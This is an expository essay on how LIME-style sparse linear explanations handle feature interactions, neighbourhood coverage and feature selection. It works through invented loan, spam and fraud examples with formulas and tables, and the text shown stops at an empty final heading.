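# What sparse linear local explanations leave out: interactions between variables and the region where they hold

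## How a sparse linear local explanation is made

A sparse linear local explanation accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model by listing a few input features with a number for each. The number is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. People want these lists because the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and forests of a thousand decision trees, have too many parts for anyone to trace how they reached a single prediction. For example, if a model predicts flu and the list shows "sneeze" and "headache" counting towards flu and "no fatigue" counting against it, a doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu.

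*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used that example to introduce LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), still the best-known method of this kind. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any model, because it treats the model as a black box, f, and only submits inputs and records outputs. The instance, x, is the single input whose prediction needs explaining. f may be very complicated as a whole, but a much simpler model may imitate it well enough near x to be useful. LIME fits such a model, the surrogate g, and uses its weights as the explanation.

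### One loan application, step by step

Say that a lender has a model that estimates the probability of repayment. An applicant has a credit score of 672, wants to borrow $8,000, earns $54,000 a year, spends 31% of that on existing debts and has held the same job for three years. The model's output is f(x) = 0.74. (Every figure in this example is invented.)

LIME needs features that a person can read, which may differ from the ones f uses. For a text, they are the words present, even if f works on long vectors of numbers that stand for words. For a photograph, they are patches of similar pixels. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes the released software for tables, which cuts each numerical column into four ranges with a quarter of the data in each. The applicant's credit score of 672 becomes a yes/no feature, "credit score between 650 and 700", and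 the five columns become five such features, all equal to 1 for the applicant by construction.

The software then makes perturbed copies of the application. For each column, it picks one of the four ranges at random, independently of the other columns, and draws a value from that range. One copy might keep the score and the amount but have a debt share of 12%. With text, LIME drops random words instead. The rule that generates the copies is called the perturbation distribution. For each copy, the software records a 1 for every feature still in the applicant's range and a 0 for every other feature.

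Next, f scores all the copies, and the running time depends on how long that takes. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction made by a random forest with 1,000 trees. Explaining a prediction made by Inception, a large image network, took them about ten minutes.

Copies that resemble the applicant should count for more, so each copy gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from x, at a rate that a setting called the kernel width controls. The weighted copies make up the neighbourhood. LIME fits a linear model to f's scores on them, keeps at most K features, and draws the weights as a bar chart. With K = 3 the bars might be these:

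| Feature of the application | Weight |
|---|---|
| Credit score between 650 and 700 | +0.17 |
| Loan amount between $5,000 and $10,000 | +0.12 |
| Debt payments above 25% of income | −0.09 |

Income and years in the job have dropped out. The fit also has a constant, say 0.48, which does not appear among the bars.

The +0.17 has a fairly exact meaning. Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for the weights, before any feature selection, that the table software approaches as the number of copies grows. If the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally, their formula simplifies to f's average score over the copies with a credit score between 650 and 700, minus its average score over the copies outside that range. With a narrower kernel, the two averages are weighted. In both cases, the other four columns vary freely within each average.

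Adding the constant and the three weights gives the surrogate's score for the applicant, 0.48 + 0.17 + 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.68, while the true output is 0.74. The two can differ because the fit trades off its errors over all the copies. *Can I trust you more?* (2018) points out that linear LIME often has an error of this kind at the input it explains. LIME's surrogate is usually not exact at the instance, meaning that g(x) does not equal f(x).

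*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two other common kinds of explanation that also give one number per feature. Gradients measure how steeply f rises or falls at x as each feature changes. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory, to divide the difference between f(x) and a baseline prediction among all the features. SHAP is not sparse, because it sets no limit on how many features receive a share.

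### The objective

In symbols, the explanation is the surrogate that solves

$$g_x = \operatorname{argmin}_{g \in G} \bigl[\, \Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) \,\bigr]$$

Here $g_x$ is the explanation of the prediction for x, and G is the family of surrogates that LIME may choose from. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly g imitates f near x, the function $\pi_x$ defines "near", and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. The argmin picks the g for which loss and penalty add up to the least. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed for decision trees or rule lists in G, but they worked with linear models, $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, on the view that lay readers may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. For these the loss is a weighted squared error:

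$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over the perturbed copies. Each copy is written both as z, the full input that f can score, and as z′, the string of 0s and 1s that g takes as input. D is a distance and σ is the kernel width.

Let $D^2$ be the number of features in a copy that fall outside the applicant's range, and set $\sigma^2 = 2$. A copy in which only the debt share has changed gets the weight exp(−1/2), about 0.61. The surrogate gives it 0.48 + 0.17 + 0.12 = 0.77. If f gives it 0.85, the copy adds 0.61 × 0.08², or about 0.0039, to the loss. A copy in which the credit score, the income and the years in the job have all changed gets the weight exp(−3/2), about 0.22. The surrogate gives it 0.48 + 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.51. If f gives it 0.31, the copy adds 0.22 × 0.20²,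 or about 0.0089. The distant copy has little more than a third of the weight but adds more to the loss, because the surrogate's error is 0.20 rather than 0.08. The best-fitting line therefore trades off errors on near and distant copies.

The penalty $\Omega$ is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite if it has more. Finding the best g under this cap would in principle require trying every set of K features, and a text of 200 different words has about 82 billion sets of six. LIME avoids this search by selecting K features with a lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so drives many of them to exactly zero. It then refits the weights of those K features by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues left the choice of K largely open, using 10 in their simulations and 6 in a study with crowd workers.

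### Interaction, fidelity, coverage and precision

Two features interact when the effect of one on f's output depends on the value of the other. Suppose that a credit score between 650 and 700 adds 0.25 to the estimated chance of repayment on a small loan but only 0.05 on a large one. No single number for the credit score's effect is right for both loans. For two features, the formal definition in *Can I trust you more?* is that they interact if f cannot be written as a function of one plus a function of the other. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example from lending, using if-then rules extracted from a model trained on Lending Club loans. A very low or very high credit score settled the prediction, but for scores in between, the loan amount mattered too.

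Fidelity is how closely g's outputs match f's, averaged over the neighbourhood. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch, so a low loss means high fidelity.

Coverage is the share of inputs to which an explanation applies, and perceived coverage is the share to which a reader thinks it applies. The literature has sometimes used "coverage" for both. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) defined coverage in *Nothing Else Matters* by how often people think they can predict the model's behaviour, which is perceived coverage. Their 2018 paper uses the word for the region where the explanation actually applies.

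Precision is the share of correct guesses among the inputs to which someone applies the explanation. If a loan officer uses the three bars above to guess f's decision on 100 of the next 1,000 applications and gets 80 right, perceived coverage is 10% and precision is 80%. High fidelity does not guarantee high precision, because fidelity is an average over artificial copies near x, while precision depends on which real applications the officer thought were similar enough.

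### The complaints as first made

The early results for LIME were good. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A list of weights is well suited to exposing this fault, because the classifier relied on a single feature that always pushed its predictions in the same direction.

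"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested faithfulness only by checking whether LIME's explanations listed the features a model used. The models tested used at most ten features for any input, so the correct features were known, and LIME's lists included more than 90% of them. A list could get a perfect score without showing how the features work together or how far from x the weights hold.

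The paper warns that f may be so non-linear, even close to x, that no linear explanation is faithful. It suggests estimating the fidelity on the perturbed copies and showing the result to the user. This estimate would be useful, but it would still be one average for the whole neighbourhood.

The complaint about interactions began as an aside in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a workshop paper from June of that year. The paper uses LIME to explain how two sentiment classifiers handled the sentence "This is not bad." One was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence in order, and it correctly classified the sentence as positive. For that prediction, LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although the words are positive only as a pair. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin acknowledge in parentheses that the linear surrogate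 does not model interactions explicitly. They included the example to promote LIME by showing that it could explain two very different classifiers in the same format.

By November, the same researchers had proposed explaining predictions with short programs instead of linear surrogates. *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin, 2016) observed that model-agnostic explanations had so far used only sparse linear models, and called lists and sets of if-then rules much more powerful. A program can contain a condition such as "respiratory illness and smoker and aged 50 or over", but a separate weight for each variable cannot express that combination. Later papers repeat the point. *bLIMEy* (2019) says a linear surrogate can explain only the importance of features. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) calls LIME perhaps the most influential method for explaining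 a finished model, but objects that scores for single features do not show which features interact.

The coverage complaint, by contrast, was meant as a criticism from the start. In *Nothing Else Matters*, also from November 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and showed LIME's explanation for someone the model predicted would earn less. They wrote that the weights give some insight into the prediction, but that a reader cannot tell whether the same weights apply to the next person. The weights may well be accurate close to the instance, but "it is not easy to know what that local region is". They added that it is unclear where within the region the linear approximation is more faithful and where it is less so. This is a separate problem, because a reader who knew the region's boundary would still not know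 which parts of the region to trust.

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues used two sentences, one containing "not bad" and the other "not good", to illustrate the problems of interactions and coverage together. In the explanation of the first sentence, "not" has a positive weight. A reader who applies that weight to the second sentence will expect "not" to make the prediction more positive there too, but it does the opposite, because its effect depends on the word next to it. This dependence is an interaction. The explanation also doesn't specify where the weight applies, so the reader can't tell that it is wrong for the second sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed using anchors, which are if-then rules that include the conditions under which they apply.

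People kept using LIME despite these problems. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing the original LIME paper by January 2025. They list 48 variants and sort the known faults into five groups: locality (the copies represent the area around x badly), fidelity, interpretability, stability (repeated runs give different weights) and efficiency. Thirty of the variants try to repair locality or fidelity, sometimes along with other faults, so that the surrogate fits better around x. The survey has no separate group for telling the reader where the fit applies, and it places anchors under interpretability.

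## What a linear fit does to interactions between variables

If f contains an interaction, a linear surrogate still returns a weight for each feature involved, and those weights include part of the interaction. With two features, a reader can calculate by hand how much of the interaction the weights include and how much the surrogate leaves out.

### Different rules, same weights

Suppose an email contains the words "free" and "prize", and a spam filter's output f depends only on these two words. Each perturbed copy of the email keeps each word with probability p, independently of the other, and all copies have equal weight in the fit.

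This is simpler than LIME's own sampling. For images, LIME keeps each patch independently with probability one half, but it then weights the altered copies by their closeness to the original (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). For text, it first draws the number of words to delete and then deletes that many at random, so the deletions are not independent (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). For tables, each column stays in its range with probability one quarter.

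If p = 0.5, copies with both words, only "free", only "prize" and neither word are equally common. Suppose the filter f outputs 1 only when both words are present (AND). Half the copies with "free" also have "prize", so f averages 0.5 among them. Among the copies without "free", f is always 0. The best-fitting weight for "free" is the difference between these averages, 0.5, and "prize" gets the same weight.

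Now suppose that either word is enough (OR). Then f is always 1 among the copies with "free" and averages 0.5 among the copies without it, so the weight on "free" is 0.5 again. The table includes two more rules. R² is the share of the variation in f's output across the copies that the linear fit reproduces.

| Rule | f with both words, one word, neither | Weight of each word | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
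| Both needed (AND) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 2/3 |
| Either suffices (OR) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 2/3 |
| Each adds half | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly one (XOR) | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

AND, OR and "each adds half" produce the same two bars, but deleting "prize" affects the output differently under each. The output falls from 1 to 0 under AND and stays at 1 under OR. It falls by 0.5, as the bar suggests, only when each word adds half. Under XOR, both words get zero weight, the same as a word the filter ignores, even though together they completely determine the output.

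The intercepts differ, but LIME's bar chart omits them, and they would not help much with more features. For example, a model might score a four-word email by adding an AND of the first two words to an OR of the last two. A second model might swap the AND and the OR. In both cases every weight is 0.5, the intercept is 0 and R² is 2/3, so even the full surrogate and its R² would not show which pair of words is joined by the AND.

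### The general rule

Any function of yes/no features is a sum of products of those features, each with a coefficient. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the two words, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. AND is $z_1 z_2$, OR is $z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$, and XOR is $z_1 + z_2 - 2 z_1 z_2$. In general,

$$f(z) = \sum_{S} a_S \prod_{i \in S} z_i, \qquad w_j = \sum_{S \ni j} a_S \, p^{|S|-1}$$

The left-hand formula sums over sets S of features, and $a_S$ is the coefficient of the product of the features in S. The right-hand formula gives the weight $w_j$ that the linear fit assigns to feature j. A product of s features adds $p^{s-1}$ times its coefficient to the weight of each of those features.

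Because the copies keep features independently, the features are uncorrelated, and the least-squares weight of feature j is f's average over the copies with j minus its average over the copies without j. A product of s features that contains j is 0 when j is absent. When j is present, the product is 1 only if the other s − 1 features are present too, which has probability $p^{s-1}$. A product that does not contain j has the same average in both groups, so it adds nothing to the weight. Summing over all the products gives the rule.

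The linear fit therefore gives each word a weight of p for AND, 1 − p for OR, and 1 − 2p for XOR. The weights for AND and OR are equal only when p = 0.5.

Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, proved a more general version of this rule, in which each feature can have its own p. They work in game theory, where the features are voters who may or may not join a coalition. They credit Hammer and Holzman (1992) with the case p = 0.5, where the weights are the Banzhaf index, a standard measure of a voter's power. One of their examples is a majority vote among three people, for which the rule gives each voter a weight of 2p − 2p². At p = 0.5 that is 0.5, so "any two of these three" is another rule with bars of that length.

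Their results also show exactly what the linear fit throws away. For two features,

$$f(z) = g(z) + a_{12}\,(z_1 - p)(z_2 - p)$$

where g is the best linear fit and $a_{12}$ is the coefficient of the product $z_1 z_2$. That coefficient is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. The surrogate's errors are therefore the same size for both rules, with opposite signs, and the average squared error is p²(1 − p)² in both cases. LIME's loss is a squared error, so reporting the fidelity alongside the weights would not separate AND from OR.

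SHAP has the same difficulty, because Marichal and Mathonet show that a feature's Shapley value is the average of these weights over all values of p from 0 to 1, and p and 1 − p both average 0.5. If the baseline is an email with neither word, the two words' Shapley values are again 0.5 and 0.5 for AND, OR and "each adds half", and 0 and 0 for XOR.

LIME's results on images agree with the rule. Garreau and Mardaoui explained a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a chosen shape is lit in a picture of a handwritten digit. When the shape lay inside one patch, that patch got a weight of 1. When it spanned s patches, each got roughly $1/2^{s-1}$, even a patch that contained only a sliver of the shape. Garreau and Mardaoui find this sensible because LIME divides the importance evenly among the only patches that matter. But for a shape across five patches, the total falls to about 5/16, with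 roughly 1/16 per patch, although the shape accounts for the whole output.

The result is similar for text, although the sampling differs. For a long text and a kernel so wide that all copies count equally, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives each word in a product of s words a weight of about 6/((s + 1)(s + 2)). That is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for a pair and 0.3 for a triple, so AND and OR again get the same weights. Their test case was a small decision tree that outputs 1 for a review containing either "food" or both "about" and "everything". For a review with all three words, the formula gives about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the others.

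Mardaoui and Garreau call such explanations meaningful because the words that the tree uses get large weights and all other words get weights near zero. That is a fair test of whether LIME finds the right words, but it doesn't test whether the weights show how the words combine. A second tree that requires "food" together with at least one of "about" and "everything" gets the same weights, 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two words. Yet the two trees give different outputs for every review that contains "food" and neither of the other words.

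### Interchangeable causes close to the instance

The ties at p = 0.5 might seem to be an accident of that value, and in a sense they are. Raising p keeps the copies closer to the instance and separates the rules:

| Rule | Weight of each feature | p = 0.26 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | p | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Either suffices (OR) | 1 − p | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
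| Exactly one (XOR) | 1 − 2p | 0.48 | 0 | −0.8 |

At p = 0.9, the linear fit gives each of the two words in an AND a weight of 0.9, with an R² of 0.95. It gives each of the two words in an OR a weight of 0.1, with an R² of 0.18.

The OR weights are so small because either word alone is enough to make the output 1. Deleting "free" changes the output only if "prize" is also missing, which happens in one copy out of ten. As p approaches 1, both weights approach zero, even though the output is 1 only because of these two words. A third word that added 0.15 to the score on its own would rank above both of the words that got the email flagged, and a surrogate limited to a few features might drop those two words.

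A model may also reject a loan applicant for two reasons, each sufficient alone. A linear explanation can give both reasons small weights, which is correct in the sense that fixing either problem alone would not help. But an applicant who reads the weights as a list of what counted against her will conclude that neither problem mattered, when fixing both would have reversed the decision.

A low R² such as 0.18 might at least serve as a warning. The average squared error gives no such warning, because it falls from 0.0625 at p = 0.5 to 0.0081 at p = 0.9 for both AND and OR. By that measure, the OR surrogate is more faithful at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.5, even though its weights are less informative.

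The column for p = 0.26 describes LIME's version for tables. Its kernel multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor for each column that has left its range, which has the same effect as raising p. With ten columns and the default kernel width, p rises only from 0.25 to about 0.26. At this value, two conditions that must both hold to change the model's output look weak, and two interchangeable conditions look strong, the reverse of the pattern at p = 0.9.

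An interaction can also make a weight wrong for the instance being explained. In the earlier example, the credit score adds 0.05 on a large loan and 0.20 more than that, or 0.25, on a small one. At p = 0.26, the rule gives the score a weight of 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.26, or about 0.10, even for an applicant who wants a small loan and for whom the score adds 0.25.

### "Not bad" and "not good"

A toy version of the two sentences Ribeiro and colleagues used in 2018, with invented scores, shows how the same simple rule can make "not" count as positive in one sentence and negative in the other.

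Suppose a toy model scores "bad" alone as −1, "good" alone as +1 and "not" alone as 0, and "not" reverses the score of the word after it. For "This movie is not bad", f is then $-z_{\text{bad}} + 2 z_{\text{not}} z_{\text{bad}}$, and the linear fit at p = 0.5 gives weights of +1 for "not" and 0 for "bad". For "not good", the weights are −1 for "not" and 0 for "good". The model treats "not" the same way in both sentences, but a reader who saw only the two charts would think that it treats the word differently in each. The reader would also think that "bad" and "good" are irrelevant, because each word's effect on its own cancels out its effect after "not", leaving a weight of 0.

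At p = 0.9 the weights are +1.8 for "not" and +0.8 for "bad". Both words now look positive, as they did in LIME's explanation of "This is not bad", although "bad" is negative whenever "not" is absent.

More copies would not solve this. LIME's standard text version only deletes words, so no copy of "not bad" contains "good". The perturbation distribution in the 2018 paper replaces missing words with similar words of the same grammatical type, so some copies may well have read "not good". But the linear model's input records only that "bad" is absent. That input is the same whether the replacement is "good" or "dull", so the model averages over these copies.

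### What LIME recovers from tables, and what it gets wrong

The formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derived for tabular data also shows which kinds of model LIME explains correctly. Their results are mostly reassuring for models without interactions. If f is a sum of functions that each use one column, a column's weight depends only on its own function. A column that f ignores gets a weight of zero, whether or not the other columns interact.

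LIME divides each column into ranges. If f is linear, a column's weight is its true coefficient times a factor, which is the column's average in the instance's range minus the mean of its averages in the other ranges. The weight can therefore be misleading even when there is no interaction. Suppose a column has five ranges with averages of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the instance falls in the middle one. The factor is 3 − (1 + 2 + 4 + 5)/4 = 0, so the weight is zero however large the coefficient is. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this effect with a linear model of ten columns, where changing the number of ranges from four to five brought all ten weights close to zero.

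The results are worse for models that partition the input space, such as decision trees. A tree divides the space into boxes and gives a constant output in each. A point is inside a box only if it meets a condition on every column that the box restricts. This is a logical AND, so the rule for products applies to each box. LIME's weights for a sum of models are the sum of its weights for each model, so its weights for a forest that averages a thousand trees are the average of its weights for each tree, including any errors in them.

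A model with two columns might output 1 inside a single box, one range wide in each direction, and 0 elsewhere. With the default kernel, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives both columns a weight of about 0.32 for an instance inside the box. If an instance shares the box's range on the first column but lies outside it on the second, changing the first column alone always leaves the output at 0, yet the formula still gives that column a weight of about 0.23. This weight is the same whether the instance is one range away on the second column or three, because the kernel depends only on how many columns differ, not on how far.

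Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a tree trained on a function with a single bump. For two instances that were far from the bump but lined up with it on the first column, LIME gave that column a large weight, although the tree was flat around them. Models built from Gaussian kernels, which are sums of smooth bumps, showed the same artefact. The problem may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. Garreau and von Luxburg note that such alignments are rarer with many columns, and they suspect that in complicated models the variation close to the instance dominates. They suggest a distance that uses the actual values as well as the ranges.

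### Would a smaller neighbourhood help?

Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) state the assumption behind local explanations, which is that zooming in on individual predictions makes explaining a model feasible. Calculus gives this some support. Any smooth function is almost linear in a small enough region, because the error of the best linear approximation shrinks with the square of the distance. If f multiplies two numerical columns and each changes by 1%, the product term that a linear fit misses is only 0.01% of the output. On this view, narrowing the kernel is enough to fix a bad linear explanation.

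The argument is sound for smooth models and very small changes to numerical features, but many of the models people want to explain are not smooth. A random forest's output changes only in steps, and Garreau and Mardaoui point out that its gradient is zero everywhere. Away from a step, the output is constant within a small enough neighbourhood, so every weight is zero. If the neighbourhood straddles a step, no straight line fits the output well, however small the neighbourhood is.

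LIME's version for tables gives the same weights, apart from sampling noise, to any two instances whose values fall in the same range in every column. If a tree rejects applicants with a credit score below 660, two otherwise identical applicants with scores of 655 and 665 get opposite decisions but the same explanation, as long as both scores fall in the same range.

With yes/no features, the smallest possible change to an email is to delete one word, so the neighbourhood can't shrink any further than that. In this smallest neighbourhood, which holds only the email and the copies with one word missing, a linear model can fit perfectly. The weights are 1 and 1 for AND, and 0 and 0 for OR. If both words are deleted, the AND surrogate predicts −1 and the OR surrogate predicts 1, but the true output is 0 in both cases.

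LIME also rarely generates copies that close. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) shows that when each patch has a one-half chance of staying, nearly all copies of a picture with many patches have about half of them masked. Pictures in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments averaged about 60 patches. A copy of a 60-patch picture has less than a one in ten million chance of keeping at least 50 patches, and LIME draws 1,000 copies by default. A narrower kernel can give distant copies less weight, but it doesn't generate closer ones.

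Even where f is smooth and the neighbourhood is tiny, the weights may not describe the changes people care about. Let u and v measure two reasons for rejecting a loan, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the estimated risk be 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v), a smooth version of OR. For an applicant with u = v = 1, the slope in both directions is zero. A linear fit close to her is almost perfectly faithful and gives both reasons a weight of zero, but removing both would reduce the risk from 1 to 0. Applicants, doctors and lenders mostly want to know about changes large enough to alter a decision, and the interaction matters for changes of that size.

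Deep networks often have flat regions of this kind. Garreau and Mardaoui tracked Inception's output as they gradually faded each patch of an image to its average colour. The output did not change linearly, and the gradient could be close to zero where the network was confident. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already noted that gradient-based importance scores can mislead where the local gradient is zero. It proposed DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input that may be far away.

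In practice, LIME for images also measures large changes. Garreau and Mardaoui compared its weights with integrated gradients, which averages the slope of f along the path from the picture to its blanked-out version. They took the top five patches from each method and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for Inception, against about 0.05 for a random choice. LIME's weights for the small network are therefore close to an average over the removal of the entire picture, and the fact that smooth functions are linear up close does not justify such an average.

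## What is lost when only a few features are kept

A linear fit gives every feature a weight, but LIME shows only the K features with the largest linear effects. A feature that matters mainly in combination with others can have a small linear effect, so LIME may drop it and keep a feature that matters much less.

### How LIME chooses the features

The paper that introduced LIME used the lasso to choose features. According to the documentation for LIME's Python package, the default is now forward selection if K, the number of features kept, is 6 or less, and a method called "highest weights" if K is larger. For tables, K is 10 unless the user changes it, so the package uses highest weights by default.

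Forward selection fits a linear model to each feature alone and keeps the feature that fits best. It then tries adding each remaining feature, keeps the best one, and repeats until it has K features. Choosing 6 features out of 10 this way takes 45 fits. The highest-weights method fits one linear model with all the features and keeps the K with the largest absolute weights. The lasso path method starts with a penalty so heavy that every weight is zero, then lowers the penalty until K features have non-zero weights.

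If the perturbed copies keep each feature independently with the same probability p, all three methods rank the features in the same order. Adding feature j to the model raises R² by $w_j^2\,p(1-p)$ divided by the variance of f, so forward selection picks the feature with the largest remaining weight. The lasso shrinks every weight towards zero by the same amount, so the largest weights are the last to reach zero.

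The three methods can give different results with other perturbation distributions, but none of them tests for interactions. Forward selection tries features together, but it fits them with a linear model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature and leaves out what they do jointly. Testing every possible set of K features would have the same limitation.

The R version of LIME can also select features by fitting a decision tree and keeping features that the tree uses (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, *Package 'lime'*). This may work better, because a tree can represent a combination of features. However, the usual algorithms grow a tree one split at a time, and they make the first split on the feature with the largest effect on its own.

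### Four joint causes and one separate cause

Suppose a model scores card payments for fraud. It adds 1.0 to the score if a payment comes from a new device, goes to a foreign address, is unusually large and happens at night. If any of the four is missing, it adds nothing. A free email account adds 0.2 regardless. In symbols,

$$f(z) = z_1 z_2 z_3 z_4 + 0.2\,z_5$$

The payment to be explained has all five features, so its score is 1.2. Removing any one of the first four would cut the score by 1.0, and removing the free email account would cut it by 0.2. By the rule for products, each of the first four gets a weight of p³:

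| Feature | Fall in the score if removed | Weight at p = 0.26 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four joint causes | 1.0 | 0.018 | 0.125 | 0.729 |
| Free email account | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At p = 0.5, a one-feature explanation includes only the free email account. With K = 3, it also includes two of the four joint causes. All four have the same true weight, so random differences between the copies determine which two appear, and a second run may produce a different pair.

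The order reverses once p exceeds about 0.585. At p = 0.9, an explanation with K = 4 lists the right four features. With K = 1, it might show only "new device, +0.73", which is misleading in another way, because a new device adds nothing without the other three features.

LIME's samplers mostly do not meet that threshold, with p = 0.5 for images and about 0.26 for tables. For a long text and a very wide kernel, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives each word in a four-word product a weight of 0.2, which would tie with the free email account.

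Choosing the free email account at p = 0.5 is correct by the standard of the linear fit, because that feature alone gives an R² of 0.15, while any one of the joint causes alone gives 0.06. Only one copy in sixteen has all four joint causes, so they rarely affect the copies' scores. But someone asking why this payment got 1.2 is asking about a case in which all four were present.

LIME's original faithfulness test was unlikely to expose this problem, because Ribeiro and colleagues set K high enough for the explanation to include every feature the model used.

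One alternative is to rank features by how much the output falls when each is removed. That gives the right order for the payment, but it fails when causes are interchangeable, because removing one of them changes nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a procedure that removes features one at a time did much worse than LIME on decision trees, which they attribute to this problem.

### Features that act only in combination

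Now suppose the fraud model adds 1.0 when the billing country and the delivery country differ, and 0.1 for a free email account. For simplicity, each country is either "home" or "abroad". The payment has a billing address abroad, a delivery address at home and a free email account, so it scores 1.1. Changing either country removes the mismatch and cuts the score to 0.1. Changing both leaves the countries mismatched, so the score stays at 1.1.

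This is the XOR pattern, so at p = 0.5 both countries get a weight of zero. The free email account gets a weight of 0.1 and ranks first.

With K = 1, LIME drops both countries. With a larger K, they compete for the remaining places with features that the model ignores completely. All of these have a true weight of zero, and with 1,000 copies their estimated weights will typically be about 0.03 above or below zero by chance. A reader who sees even a short bar for "billing country" might think to check it, but has no reason to if LIME drops the feature.

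At p = 0.26, by contrast, each country gets −0.48, large enough for it to stay in the list. The billing country would then appear in the explanation as evidence against fraud, although changing it would remove nearly all of the score.

### Soft penalties and hard budgets

LIME's limit of K features is a hard budget. A lasso used on its own applies a soft penalty instead. In the form documented for scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.lars_path*, a routine in a widely used Python library, it minimises

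$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - Xw \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Here y holds the model's scores for the n copies, X holds their features and w holds the weights. The second term adds a penalty of α for each unit of absolute weight but does not limit the number of features.

In the first payment example at p = 0.5, the penalty moves each weight towards zero by 4α. If α = 0.02, the free email account keeps a weight of 0.12 and each joint cause keeps 0.045. If α = 0.035, the email account keeps 0.06 and the weights of all four joint causes fall to zero. Apart from sampling noise, no value of α keeps only two of the four. The soft penalty therefore treats equal features equally, whereas a hard budget of three features has to choose among them arbitrarily.

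The soft penalty has two drawbacks. It makes every weight too small, which is why LIME refits the weights after using the lasso to choose features. It also gives no control over the length of the list, so the same α might leave two bars for one payment and forty for the next.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) argues that because human attention is limited, a linear surrogate should have at most k non-zero weights, counting the constant. It also requires the surrogate to be exact at the instance being explained. Finding the best such surrogate is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The paper gives one method that finds the optimum for moderate-sized problems and a faster one that approximates it.

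Requiring the surrogate to match the model's score exactly can make the effect of a tight limit on features worse. Suppose the surrogate for the first payment may have a constant and one feature, and must output 1.2 for that payment. At p = 0.5, the least-squares choice is still the free email account, but its weight rises from 0.2 to about 1.14. The surrogate now matches the score only because it credits the email account with most of the effect of the four missing features.

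SHAP has a similar conflict between brevity and exactness. Its values and the baseline add up to the prediction, a condition called local accuracy. Koriche and colleagues point out that keeping only the k largest values breaks this condition. If the baseline is a payment with none of the five features, the four joint causes get 0.25 each and the free email account gets 0.2, for a total of 1.2. The three largest values add up to only 0.75. The missing 0.45 belongs to the other two features, so scaling up the three visible bars to cover it would credit the wrong features.

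The gap can be much larger with many features. If a photograph has 60 patches with equal values, any five account for only a twelfth of the total. An extra bar labelled "all other features" would make the bars add up to the total, but it wouldn't show which features were left out.

### What the display leaves out

In LIME's Python package, the fitting routine returns the feature weights, the intercept, R² and the surrogate's output for the instance, but the function that lists the explanation returns only pairs of features and weights. The R package includes the intercept, R² and the surrogate's output in its results table. Neither package's documented output includes the total weight of the features that LIME dropped.

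By default, the Python version fits a weight for every patch of an image but marks at most five patches, all with positive weights. A patch that counted strongly against the prediction is not marked unless the user changes the setting.

Each of the missing numbers would help in some cases. In the first payment example at p = 0.5 with K = 1, the visible bar is 0.2 and the dropped weights add up to 0.5. The constant is about 0.06, so the surrogate's output is 0.26, far below the true score of 1.2. In the example with mismatched countries, the dropped weights add up to a reassuring zero, but R² is only 0.01. A reader with all these numbers would know that both explanations had missed something important, but not which features to examine.

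### Why keep the list short?

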